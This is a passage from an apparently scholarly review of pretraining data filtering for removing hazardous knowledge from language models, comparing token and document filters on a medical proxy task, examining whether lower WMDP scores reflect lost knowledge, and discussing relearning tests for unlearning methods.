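Another way to avoid the floor is to measure loss on the answers to exam questions. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did this in *DETER*, which reused the medical task with models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. They gave each model a question and measured the probability it assigned to the text of the correct answer. This is closer to what an exam tests than loss on research papers is.

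### Removing tokens instead of documents

Medical text is scattered across the web. Only about 23% of the documents in FineWeb-Edu contain no medical tokens, according to Rathi and Radford's classifier. Their document classifier flags 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents are medical. A document filter therefore removes a lot of non-medical text and still leaves many medical passages in the corpus.

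They compared three methods with an unfiltered baseline:

- Document filtering drops every document that the classifier flags.
- Loss masking leaves the whole document in the input but skips the training signal for predicting medical tokens. The model can read "catheter" when it predicts a later word, but it never practises producing "catheter" itself.
- Token removal also replaces each medical token in the input with a placeholder, so the model doesn't read it either.

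Token filtering needs a label for every token. The researchers produced these labels with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. They found 600 medical features in Google's Gemma 2 9B. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it was next to a medical token and activated at least one. They then trained a much smaller classifier on these labels. The classifier reads the text in both directions because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or computer security, depending on the words around it.

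### What it means for one filter to dominate another

A stricter filter usually raises loss on both medicine and biology, so comparing two filters at one threshold each can be misleading. Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models on data filtered at a range of thresholds, which removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and plotted medical loss against biology loss. At any medical loss, token filtering gave a lower biology loss than document filtering.

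Suppose a document filter that raises medical loss by 0.5 also raises biology loss by 0.10, while a token filter that raises medical loss by the same amount raises biology loss by only 0.04. If the token filter also raises biology loss less at every other level of medical loss, a developer would prefer it however much they value biology. If each filter did better at some levels of medical loss, the choice would depend on how much biology the developer was willing to give up.

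Glarou and Jaggi provide an independent comparison, though with only one threshold per filter at each size. The table shows how much each filter raised loss on the correct answers to exam questions, relative to no filter:

| Parameters | Document filter, medicine | Document filter, biology | Token removal, medicine | Token removal, biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 0.49 | 2.39 | 0.80 |
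| 224 million | 1.24 | 0.30 | 2.47 | 0.61 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 0.40 | 2.61 | 0.72 |
| 1,030 million | 1.27 | 0.44 | 3.04 | 1.01 |

Token removal raised medical loss more than document filtering did at every model size, but it also raised biology loss more. With both filters, medical loss rose about three to four times as much as biology loss. On these figures, token removal is the stronger filter but not clearly the more selective one. Only a threshold sweep could show whether a stricter document filter would match token removal.

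### Compute slowdown

A rise in loss is hard to interpret on its own, so Rathi and Radford convert it into training compute:

compute slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss

Suppose every tenfold increase in compute lowers an unfiltered model's medical loss by 10%, giving losses of 4.00, 3.60 and 3.24 for 1, 10 and 100 units of compute. If a filtered model trained with 100 units has a loss of 3.60, an unfiltered model reaches the same loss with 10 units, so the slowdown is 100/10 = 10.

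If the filtered model's loss falls by only 5% for each tenfold increase in compute, it would need about 110 times more compute, rather than ten times more, to reach 3.24. Rathi and Radford found that medical loss falls more slowly with compute in filtered models, which is why the slowdown grows with scale.

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold for token removal and around 30-fold for document filtering. The researchers increased training tokens in proportion to parameters, so compute grew with the square of the parameter count. Dividing 1.8 billion by the square roots of 7,000 and 30 gives equivalent model sizes of about 22 million and 330 million parameters. The token-removal model therefore predicts medical text about as well as a 22-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered data, and the document-filtered model about as well as a 330-million-parameter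 one.

The figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extending the baseline's curve below its smallest model, which has 61 million parameters, because the series covers only about a 900-fold range of compute. The paper describes the method as interpolation, though. It also lists settings for a 13-million-parameter model, which would extend the series far enough to include 7,000, but mentions using that size only in a classifier. It is safer to read 7,000 as "thousands". The figure for document filtering is well inside the 900-fold range.

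In models of up to 521 million parameters, waiting until 40% of the way through training to start masking medical tokens made the filter about ten times less effective by this measure. That fits with Deep Ignorance, where most of the difference in cloze scores appeared before the final phase of training.

### Why loss may exaggerate the effect

Rathi and Radford acknowledge that loss is a "privileged" measure for loss masking, because the method acts directly on the loss for medical tokens. A masked model is never trained to predict a medical word, and at all unmasked positions it is trained to predict some other word. The medical word's probability can become tiny even if the model has learned something about the word from seeing it in the text. A few such words can dominate the average loss, since lowering a probability from 0.01 to 0.00001 adds 6.9 to the loss on that token.

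The test text may also favour token filtering. The medical test set came from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and the researchers removed its non-medical tokens with the same feature-based method they used to label the token classifier's training data. The test therefore concentrates on the kind of token that classifier was trained to find. The document classifier was trained on a language model's labels for whole documents, so part of the gap between 7,000 and 30 may reflect the token filter's closer match to the test.

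High loss can also be easy to reverse. RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a trained model's internal activity on a chosen subject, raised medical loss to 10.73. That is about three times the loss of the token-removal model and close to the 11.5 that would result from guessing evenly among the roughly 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary. But the RMU model's loss fell steeply within a few steps of fine-tuning.

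### Exam questions and written answers

To check the results without relying on loss, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on 122,000 examples from general question sets. This raised accuracy on similar held-out questions from 23% to 66%, so the models had learned the format. The filtered models scored around chance on Indian medical entrance exams and US medical licensing questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, and neither kind of filter noticeably affected other subjects. Cloze scoring before fine-tuning gave similar results. In Deep Ignorance, by contrast, the filtered models fell to chance only on cloze questions.

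The exam results are good evidence that filtering weakened the models' medical knowledge. They can't confirm the size of the slowdown, because once a model scores at chance, a stronger filter can't lower its score further. Models trained with token filtering scored lower than those trained with document filtering on the US questions and the medical part of MMLU, but the difference in accuracy was much less pronounced than the difference between a 7,000-fold and a 30-fold slowdown.

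The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4 grade written answers to common health questions for relevance, coherence and correctness. According to the main text, token filtering made answers four times less relevant and coherent and ten times less correct, but the caption of the corresponding chart puts the drop at three times for relevance and coherence and up to twenty times for correctness. If "up to" refers to the more effective of the two token methods, that could explain the difference in the correctness figures, but not the difference in the figures for relevance and coherence.

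The models' sample answers differ greatly. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly answered contaminated food. The document-filtered model's answer also mentioned food but contained several errors. The loss-masked model's answer listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Filtering made answers to ordinary instructions only very slightly worse, though this comparison used a single seed.

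### Training a filtered model to refuse

Deep Ignorance left open whether filtering a subject out of a model's training data would make the model worse at recognising requests it should refuse. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their chat models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and did not refuse notably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

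The researchers suggest that a filtered model only needs to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This would also explain why the internal activity of small models trained with token filtering was much less useful than the unfiltered model's for separating text on neurology from text on infectious disease. A developer who removed a whole subject this way might struggle to train the model to refuse only the dangerous questions about that subject.

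### Do better classifiers make better filters?

Rathi and Radford tested the effect of classifier mistakes by flipping some of their best classifier's labels at random. That classifier agreed with the original labels on 89% of tokens. If a share r of its labels is flipped, the error rate becomes

1 − [0.89 × (1 − r) + 0.11 × r]

so flipping 5% raises it from 11% to about 15%. Small increases like this made the filter much less effective, while further errors mattered less when the error rate was already high. Real mistakes are rarely random, though. A classifier may consistently miss one kind of passage, which leaves a whole topic in the corpus instead of scattered words from every topic.

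A weak classifier can still be useful with a stricter threshold, which makes it remove nearly all the medical text, along with a good deal of harmless text. The researchers found that the removal hurt larger models less, but stricter filtering made the models worse at everything to some extent.

They also compared six token classifiers whose F1 ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. They set each threshold to remove exactly 20% of tokens, then trained models of up to 521 million parameters on what remained. Better classifiers generally made better filters. At Anthropic, adding the classifier with the highest F1 had slightly raised the hazard score.

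The designs differ in ways that could explain this. Rathi and Radford compared classifiers that all did the same job, measured F1 on real web pages, and removed the same amount of text with every filter. Chen and colleagues measured F1 on synthetic exam answers and did not report matching the amount removed. F1 therefore seems useful for ranking similar classifiers on realistic text, but not for choosing between different kinds of filter. For example, Rathi and Radford's document classifier had a higher F1 than their token classifier (0.94 against 0.89) but made a worse filter. The two scores come from different labels, one for whole documents and the other for tokens.

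Labels for whole documents may be enough to train a token classifier. When the researchers gave every token its document's label, the resulting filter was only slightly worse. Token classifiers trained on labels from a weaker model could also outperform that model, while document classifiers trained on such labels did worse than it.

### Subject labels and influence on capability

A hazard filter needs to find the text that improves a capability. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that a classifier that recognises medical text can only approximate this, because a model learns nothing new from some medical tokens and some text that mentions no medicine may help it reason about patients. They argue that the drop in medical performance shows the approximation works well at scale.

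Their tests may not be demanding enough to show that. They based their definition of medicine mainly on the topics in the exams they later used, and most of those exams test knowledge that medical text states directly. A skill that draws on many subjects would be a harder test of the filter.

Replying to check in chess is an example of such a skill. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models on games in which no player was ever in check, then showed them positions with a check. Among the legal replies, these models ranked the move actually played first in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models that had seen checks. A filter with perfect labels for "positions with a check" would have removed every example, but the models had learned from ordinary positions most of what they needed to choose a good reply.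 They had not learned the rule that a player must deal with the check. In a related experiment, models that saw replies to check during training but were never trained to predict them put about half their probability on moves that ignored the check.

So a hazard filter might remove all the text on a dangerous procedure and still leave most of the underlying skill in place. The influence estimates described earlier would help only if they could trace that skill to the ordinary text the model learned it from.

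### Evidence on larger models

Marosi and Antal also offer an explanation for why filtering becomes more effective as models improve. They kept a share f of a skill's training examples and compared models that predicted all other text equally well. For replies to check, the odds of a legal move followed

odds with filtering / odds without filtering = (f + τ) / (1 + τ)

where τ is how much the rest of the corpus teaches the skill, relative to the skill's own examples. As the models improved, τ fell from about 0.15 to about 0.015. With no examples left, the ratio therefore falls from 0.13 to 0.015, so the filtered model drops further behind. With a tenth of the examples left, it falls only from 0.22 to 0.11, and it can't go below 0.10 however small τ becomes. On this account, scale strengthens a filter only up to a limit set by what the filter misses.

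The formula worked without adjustment for chess and for recalling capital cities, but less well for other skills. The researchers also tested a filter on whole documents with a seven-billion-parameter model. After they cut text about the Rust programming language to 3% of its usual share, 18% of the model's Rust programs compiled, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to a real hazard in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Protein language models learn to predict missing parts of protein sequences, and can help researchers judge how a mutation will affect a protein. The study removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Predictions about mutations in viral proteins got significantly worse only at 650 million and 3 billion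 parameters. Smaller models had learned little about this task even without filtering, so testing only those models would have suggested that the filter had no effect on it. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation between predictions and laboratory results on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases.

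The effect varied widely between virus families. Correlation fell by 0.342 for retroviruses, which include HIV, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. A filter could therefore look effective on average while barely lowering the correlation for a virus that matters. The trend with size is also uncertain because the researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

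Maiwald and colleagues report that another study, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), found the same trend in language models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The evidence from *DETER* is weaker, because the document filter raised medical loss by about the same amount at 113 million parameters as at a billion. This is consistent with a growing compute slowdown, since each tenfold increase in compute usually lowers loss by less than the one before, so the same gap in loss represents more compute in a larger model. Whether filtering is "more effective with scale" therefore depends partly on whether its effect is measured in loss or in compute.

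Mohri and colleagues found that large models eventually do better without a quality filter, possibly for the same reason. A larger model can learn more from the text that a filter removes, so it loses more capability when that text is filtered out. Hazard filters are meant to have this effect.

The trend may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that it could reverse if very capable models can learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses. Gu, Lyu and colleagues found a sudden jump in this kind of learning in experiments with invented biographies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the effect of model and data size on filtering as an open question.

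### Medicine as a stand-in for weapons knowledge

Medicine is a practical test subject because it has a technical vocabulary, established exams and a closely related subject, biology, that a filter should keep. Medical text is also far more common than text about weapons. The document classifier flagged 18% of FineWeb-Edu, while the narrowest filter in Deep Ignorance removed less than 1% of pretraining documents. If a filter misses 2% of medical documents, those documents make up 0.36% of the corpus, which could still teach a model a lot of medicine. At the same miss rate, a subject that makes up 1% of the corpus would leave only 0.02%. In this respect, the medical test may underestimate how well filtering works on rare hazards.

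Medical text is probably easier to label than more specialised text. Gemma had hundreds of medical features, but Rathi and Radford caution that a small model may lack suitable ones for a narrower subject. They could also choose a convenient boundary by defining medicine to include virology and immunology. The filter could then remove both, and the biology tests did not need to check that the model still knew them. A filter for biological weapons would have to separate dangerous methods from vaccine research within virology, and those two kinds of text share much more vocabulary than medicine and the rest of biology do.

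## Whether a lower WMDP score means less knowledge

Rathi and Radford could test their medical filter with existing licensing questions for doctors. Anthropic and O'Brien's team both tested their weapons filters with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), and in both studies filtering lowered the score. The filtered models may know less about the subject, but they may also have had less practice with four-option questions or be worse at guessing from clues in the options. The filters may also have removed the papers the questions were based on and left most of the practical knowledge in other documents.

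### The questions and the papers behind them

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind DCLM, wrote *The WMDP Benchmark* to give researchers a public measure of hazardous knowledge, because AI companies kept most of their own tests private. Academics and technical consultants wrote 4,157 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, at a cost of more than $200,000. They used threat models that divide an attack into stages such as planning, design, building and testing, and wrote questions an attacker might face at those stages. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

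A public test of weapons instructions would help attackers, so WMDP's developers distinguished basic science that a model should keep, specialist knowledge close to a weapon, and the dangerous details themselves. WMDP tests the specialist knowledge, which the paper describes as a "precursor, neighbor, or component" of the dangerous details. Two more experts reviewed each biology and chemistry question for sensitive information, and the developers removed whatever reviewers flagged.

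Li, Pan and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack. They draw a weaker conclusion from a high score, because a model may know the facts without being able to combine them into a working sequence of steps. Designers of hazard filters rely on the claim about low scores.

The main evidence that WMDP scores track knowledge more dangerous than the public questions test comes from 122 biology questions that the team withheld as too sensitive and used as a private test. The team applied an unlearning method to two models, and each model's accuracy on the private questions was similar to its accuracy on the public ones both before and after unlearning. This evidence is limited because an accuracy near 50% on 122 questions has a standard error of about 4.5 points, and both sets came from the same writing process. It is also weaker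 evidence about filtering than about unlearning. The unlearning method changed how a model processed whole topics, so it would probably affect any question on them. A filter removes individual documents, so it could remove the pages behind the public questions but miss those behind the private ones.

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from the hazard papers that make up WMDP's "forget" set, which the WMDP team released to help others develop unlearning methods. The set includes the questions' source papers, but the release does not match questions to papers. The public biology test has 1,273 questions, down from an original count of 1,520. If each question had its own source paper, the sources would make up about 5% of the 24,453 papers in the set.

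### Practice with four-option questions

A filter that removes biology may also remove quizzes and exam pages, which may leave the model worse at the multiple-choice format. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the unfiltered baseline and the model trained with the weak filter on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from MMLU's training questions. They first filtered these documents with their blocklist so that fine-tuning would not teach the missing biology.

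If lack of practice had caused the lower score, the filtered model should have gained more from practice than the baseline did. On the 868 questions that remain after removing those most open to guessing, the baseline rose from 43.6% to 45.6% and the filtered model from 33.9% to 35.8%. These percentages work out to gains of 18 questions for the baseline and 17 for the filtered model, so the gap between them went from 84 questions to 85.

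One reason to doubt that this was good practice is that both models got worse at MMLU, by 2.1 and 3.2 points, after training on MMLU's own practice questions. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the models already knew the format from the FLAN instructions in their annealing data, but badly tuned fine-tuning could also have lowered the scores. They also did not repeat the test with the strong filter, which removed more of the annealing data.

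The ordinary MMLU scores are better evidence, because MMLU uses the same lettered format and covers mostly unrelated subjects. A model that had become worse at answering in that format would score lower on both tests. The scores in the main results imply that the strong filter removed 42% of the baseline's above-chance score on the 868 WMDP biology questions and 9% on MMLU. The weak filter removed 50% on the biology questions and less than 1% on MMLU. Lost skill with the format can therefore explain very little of the drop on WMDP, at least for the weak filter.

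### Options that give the answer away

Always choosing the longest option requires no knowledge of biology and would score 46% on the public biology questions. The strong-filter model scored only 39.9% on them. A score well above 25% on the full test is therefore poor evidence that a model knows anything about the subject.

To find the questions most open to this kind of guessing, O'Brien and colleagues gave three larger models the options without the questions. The models chose correctly 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1% of the time. If their successes had been independent, all three would have been right on about 179 questions. All three were right on 405, which suggests that they used many of the same clues. The researchers called these 405 questions "shortcut" and the other 868 "robust".

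The table gives accuracy on each set. The last two columns, calculated from those accuracies, show how much of the baseline's above-chance score each filter removed.

| Questions | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter | Removed by strong filter | Removed by weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% | 46% | 42% |
| 405 shortcut | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% | 50% | 34% |
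| 868 robust | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% | 47% | 51% |

The strong filter's scores contain an error. Its percentages correspond to 199 correct answers on the shortcut questions and 301 on the robust ones, a total of 500, but its score on the full test corresponds to 508. The other two models' figures add up exactly. If the mistake is in the robust score, the true figure is 35.6%, and the filter removed 42% rather than 47%. The corrected score is close to the 35.4% that the main results give for the same model.

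Filtering led to a substantial loss on the robust questions, where guessing from the options is harder. If it had mainly made the models worse at exploiting clues, the loss should be concentrated in the shortcut questions, but the two sets show similar losses for the strong filter, and the robust questions show the larger loss for the weak filter. Question sampling alone gives these percentages standard errors of about 6 points for the shortcut questions and 10 for the robust ones, so the data can't show which set really lost more.

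Shortcut questions may also test knowledge. A model can sometimes answer without the question because it knows that one option is a true statement about biology and the other three are false. The strong filter lowered accuracy on the shortcut questions by 24 points, which would be surprising if the baseline had only been choosing long answers. Some of that drop is probably lost knowledge too, so discarding every shortcut question also discards some evidence about knowledge.

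The robust questions still contain clues, because the researchers removed a question only if all three models got it right. Subtracting the 405 questions that all three got right from each model's total shows that the models answered 33.5%, 28.7% and 26.8% of the robust questions correctly without seeing the questions themselves. The strong-filter model, which could see them, scored 35.4%. If a model of its size could score 30% from clues alone, the strong filter would have removed 59% of the baseline's remaining advantage instead of 42%. Finding the right floor would require running the filtered models themselves on the options alone, which would be easy because the models are public.

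Another experiment suggests that a WMDP score can rise without any gain in correct knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the forget papers to contain false biology, then mixed them into the final phase of a filtered model's training. One version was meant to look plausible to a non-expert, and the other replaced the specialist content with a jumble of school-level cell biology. They hoped that false beliefs would make the true facts harder to learn later. On most of their evaluations, the false papers were more likely to raise the model's score than to lower it. They suspect that the papers made the model familiar enough with biological language to exploit clues in the test. The rewriting may also have left some true facts in place, particularly in the plausible version, so the evidence is only suggestive.

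### Why cloze scores fell further

The strong filter removed 42% of the above-chance score on lettered questions and all of it with cloze scoring. In cloze scoring, the model never sees the options together, so it can't compare them or eliminate the odd one out, and it doesn't need to answer with a letter. The drop on cloze is therefore the strongest evidence against explaining the result by lost format skill or lost clues.

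One result suggests that the remaining score on lettered questions may be guesswork. O'Brien and colleagues searched for a change to the models' internal activity that would make them answer 32 biology questions correctly, then applied it to other questions. The change was surprisingly effective on lettered questions but did not help on cloze questions, which have no options to choose between. O'Brien and colleagues think it may have strengthened general habits for answering multiple-choice questions, which would explain the difference.

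But cloze scoring can also hide knowledge. Suppose the correct answer is a technical term and a wrong answer is an everyday phrase. The term was rare in the filtered model's training data, so without the question the model gives the term's tokens an average probability of 0.05 and the phrase's tokens 0.20. Adding the question raises the term to 0.10 and leaves the phrase at 0.20. The model has learned that the term fits this question, but cloze scoring marks the model wrong because the phrase is still more probable. Dividing each probability by its value without the question would give the term a ratio of 2 and the phrase a ratio of 1, so the model would be marked right. The study corrected only for length. Reporting scores under each correction would show how much of the drop comes from unfamiliar vocabulary.

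The two formats also test different abilities. Someone may recognise an author's name in a list but be unable to recall it unprompted, and the same may be true of a model with weak traces of a fact. Gemma 3 4B, a smaller open model from Google, scored about the same as the unfiltered baseline on cloze (36.2% against 36.3%) but nine points higher on the robust lettered questions (52.4% against 43.2%), which shows how loosely scores on the two formats are related.

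Some of the difference may come from which questions each set includes. The cloze set leaves out 197 questions that make no sense without the options but keeps many shortcut questions, so it shares as few as 671 questions with the robust set. The baseline was also only 11 points above guessing on cloze, so it was hard to distinguish a model that knows a few answers from one that knows none. Read cautiously, the results suggest that the filtered model can rarely produce these facts unaided, but the lettered score does not show how many it can still recognise.

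Li, Pan and colleagues looked more directly for knowledge that a model doesn't show in its answers. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to pick the right option on half of the questions, then tested it on the other half. On unlearned models, it did only slightly better than chance. A probe could also reveal hidden knowledge in a filtered model. But if it found none, that would be weak evidence that the knowledge was absent, because in a separate experiment with the same unlearning method, fine-tuning restored a model's score on the cybersecurity questions.

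### A filter and a test from the same papers

The remaining explanation, that the filters were fitted to the test, is harder to dismiss. O'Brien and colleagues used forget papers both to choose their blocklist terms and to train their classifier, then judged the filter with questions that came partly from those papers. The problem is milder for Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, who tested their classifiers on answers to WMDP questions and chose the filter and threshold by WMDP score. Their post doesn't say that the chosen classifier was trained on WMDP, so its 33% reduction is some evidence that a filter built from other material can lower the score.

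The practice is also common in unlearning research. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses WMDP's papers as the material to forget and WMDP's questions to test whether the model has forgotten it.

Some overlap is harmless and unavoidable, since a filter for dangerous biology has to target the subject that the test covers. Papers chosen by biosecurity experts contain the knowledge in question, so they are a sensible place to learn what such text looks like. The filter also generalised beyond individual papers, since the blocklist flagged 98% of the hazard documents in a test that included papers not used to build it.

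The strong filter removed so much text that the simplest version of the objection is unlikely. The pretraining corpus had about 410 million web documents, and the filter removed 8.42% of them, or roughly 35 million, which is about 1,400 for every paper in the forget set. Most of the drop in cloze scores also appeared before annealing, when the models had trained only on web text. The pretraining data probably contained some of the sources, since some open-access papers are on the web, but the filter clearly removed far more than those.

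A blocklist could still lower the WMDP score more than it lowers general laboratory skill. Some WMDP questions ask what a particular study found. A model can learn the answer only from that study and the few documents that discuss it, and nearly all of them share its technical vocabulary. A blocklist made from such papers will catch those documents easily. General laboratory skill appears in many more places, including protocols, forum posts and textbooks, often in plainer words. Li, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that memorised facts may be over-represented in the biology questions, because many of those questions come from open-access papers that were probably in models' training data.

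The filter and test may also miss the same dangerous knowledge. WMDP leaves out some dangerous areas because naming them in public would be risky. Its questions and forget papers follow the same list of six topics, and the blocklist is based on those papers. If the list omits a seventh area with its own vocabulary, the blocklist would let much of that text through, and no question would detect the failure. A low score would accurately reflect the model's knowledge of the six topics but would not measure its knowledge of the seventh, which might be more dangerous because the experts chose not to publish questions on it.

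### Controls that could separate the explanations

An independently written test would check for shared blind spots. MMLU's virology questions, which predate WMDP by about four years, could serve as this second hazard test. O'Brien and colleagues left them out of their test of harmless biology. Li, Pan and colleagues show that these questions can be informative: their unlearning method lowered one model's virology score from 52.4% to 22.9%, but its college biology score only from 65.3% to 64.6%. Harder specialist tests exist, but a 6.9-billion-parameter model might score near chance on them even without a filter. The 122 private questions would be better matched in difficulty, but their owners would have to agree to run them on the filtered models.

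O'Brien and colleagues created a new test of 1,000 questions and told the language model that wrote them to avoid making the correct option the longest. This addresses one of the clues that can give away answers in WMDP. But the questions came from abstracts in the forget set, so the test shares its sources with the filter.

Testing on held-out topics would show whether a filter catches hazards beyond its examples. Its designers could build the blocklist and classifier from papers on five of WMDP's topics, then test the trained model on questions about the sixth. If accuracy on the sixth fell almost as far as on the others, the filter would probably work on hazards that nobody had listed. This design is limited by the number of questions per topic. In the original count, the largest biology topic had 345 and one of the smaller ones had 152. The strong filter lowered accuracy on lettered questions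 by about eight points. For a drop of that size, the standard error would be roughly 3.7 points with 345 questions and 5.6 with 152. Only the largest topics have enough questions for a reasonably clear result, and each held-out topic would need its own training run.

Testing with paraphrased questions takes less compute because it needs no new training. If the baseline does well partly because it memorized a sentence from a source paper, rewording the question and its options should lower the baseline's score and narrow the gap between the models. If the gap stays the same, the baseline's advantage doesn't depend on the original wording. Paraphrasing matters most for cloze, which scores the exact words of an answer. Paraphrasing can't detect blind spots, since a reworded question still covers the same topic.

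The last control is to build the filter without using WMDP, for example from a written policy or a list of dangerous agents that experts draw up separately. WMDP could then be an independent test, provided the designers also chose the filter's threshold without looking at WMDP scores. Chen and colleagues built their classifier partly in this way, but they used WMDP scores to choose the threshold. The two studies of weapons filters report only partial versions of these controls. For now, their results support the claim that filtering removed much of the factual knowledge on WMDP's topics more strongly than they support any claim about dangerous biology in general.

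### From test answers to laboratory work

Knowing facts is also different from being able to help someone do something. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured that difference in a randomised laboratory trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but no language models. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each came from.

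The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with the models cutting the chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

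A later analysis, not planned in advance, combined results from all five tasks. Access to models multiplied the estimated chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. The models most likely gave a modest benefit, much smaller than their strong scores on biology tests might suggest.

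Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Much laboratory skill is also easier to show than to describe, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Participants who relied on models for the assembly task ordered materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones, because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents.

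The trial compared people with and without models, not filtered models with unfiltered ones, so it bears on filters only indirectly. It supports Li, Pan and colleagues' claim that a high score doesn't establish that a model is dangerous, but it doesn't test their claim about low scores. The trial used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case because both the models and people's skill with them are improving.

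The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded compared with 55.3% of those without. This is a routine biology technique, so a narrow filter would probably leave most text about it in the corpus. Such a filter could lower the WMDP score without changing the kind of help that novices seem to have received. Deep Ignorance's blocklist is broader. A published sample of its terms includes a standard growth medium and a common DNA-copying enzyme, so the strong filter may well have removed ordinary protocols too. That might reduce practical help to an attacker, but also to students who need the same protocols. The WMDP score would not show this difference between the two filters.

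A laboratory trial of filtering itself would need many more people. It would need about 350 in each group, or 700 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 6% and 12%. It would also need a filtered model good enough to be worth consulting. The 6.9-billion-parameter models that O'Brien's team released have no instruction tuning, and even those trained on unfiltered data answer only about half of WMDP's biology questions correctly. Counting intermediate steps instead of complete successes would reduce the number of participants needed, because many more people get partway through the work than finish it.

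## Whether the capability returns with fine-tuning or documents in the prompt

A WMDP score describes a model as released. A relearning test measures how far the score recovers after further training, and an open-book test measures how well the model answers when the prompt supplies the facts. In Deep Ignorance, filtering resisted further training far better than a safeguard added after pretraining, but it did not stop the models from using a passage that contained the answer.

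### What the speed of relearning can show

A model may score at chance on a subject because it never saw the subject in training, or because it learned the subject and its developer then used an unlearning method that suppresses the answers. Fine-tuning the model on a little text about the subject may distinguish the two cases. Quick recovery suggests that fine-tuning only had to undo the suppression, while slow recovery suggests that the model had to learn each fact.

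Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that this kind of fine-tuning test lacks a reliable baseline, so it is hard to say what counts as a quick return. If a score returns after 500 steps, the step count alone can't show whether the model remembered the answers or learned them. A model trained on filtered data can serve as the baseline for an unlearning method because it is close to a model that never had the knowledge, but that doesn't help judge the filter itself.

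Slow recovery is also ambiguous. Some safeguards are designed to make fine-tuning less effective, so knowledge still in the parameters might take a long time to reappear.

### Testing on facts that the fine-tuning data leave out

Deeb and Roger avoid the baseline problem by fine-tuning on some facts and testing on others. They use facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and split them at random into five groups of 157. They apply an unlearning method to all the facts, fine-tune the model on four groups (628 facts) and test it on the fifth. The fine-tuning data contain no answers to the test questions, so if the model can answer them, the answers must already have been in its parameters.

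The design rests on a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine that it had been founded in 1949 and that the training text had said so. If unlearning really removes the fact, the final parameters would not differ in any predictable way between the two cases, and nobody could recover the year from them. Deeb and Roger write this as

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ stands for the trained parameters, U for the unlearning method, Y for the answer, and I for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

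An invented example shows how the test separates hidden facts from missing ones. A researcher has 1,000 independent four-option questions, uses 800 for fine-tuning and tests three models on the other 200:

| Model | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 70% |
| Unlearned, with the facts hidden | 28% | 64% |
| Never trained on the facts | 28% | 30% |

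Fine-tuning might bring all three models above 90% on the 800 questions it covers, so their final scores on those questions would not distinguish them. On the other 200 questions, only the model with hidden facts would improve much.

Deeb and Roger summarise such results with a recovery rate, the unlearned model's accuracy after fine-tuning divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. Here it is 64/70, or 91%. The model that never saw the facts would get 43%, because correct guesses count towards the rate. Correcting for chance changes the two figures to 87% and 11%.

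The researchers applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was above 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had not done much damage to other abilities. One set of facts was a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. The methods had apparently hidden most of the knowledge without removing it.

The control was to fine-tune a model on the random birthdays of some invented people and test it on the birthdays of others. A model that had never seen any of them answered at most 31.2% of the 157 questions correctly. That is within two standard errors of guessing, so fine-tuning had not taught the model a trick for answering the held-out questions.

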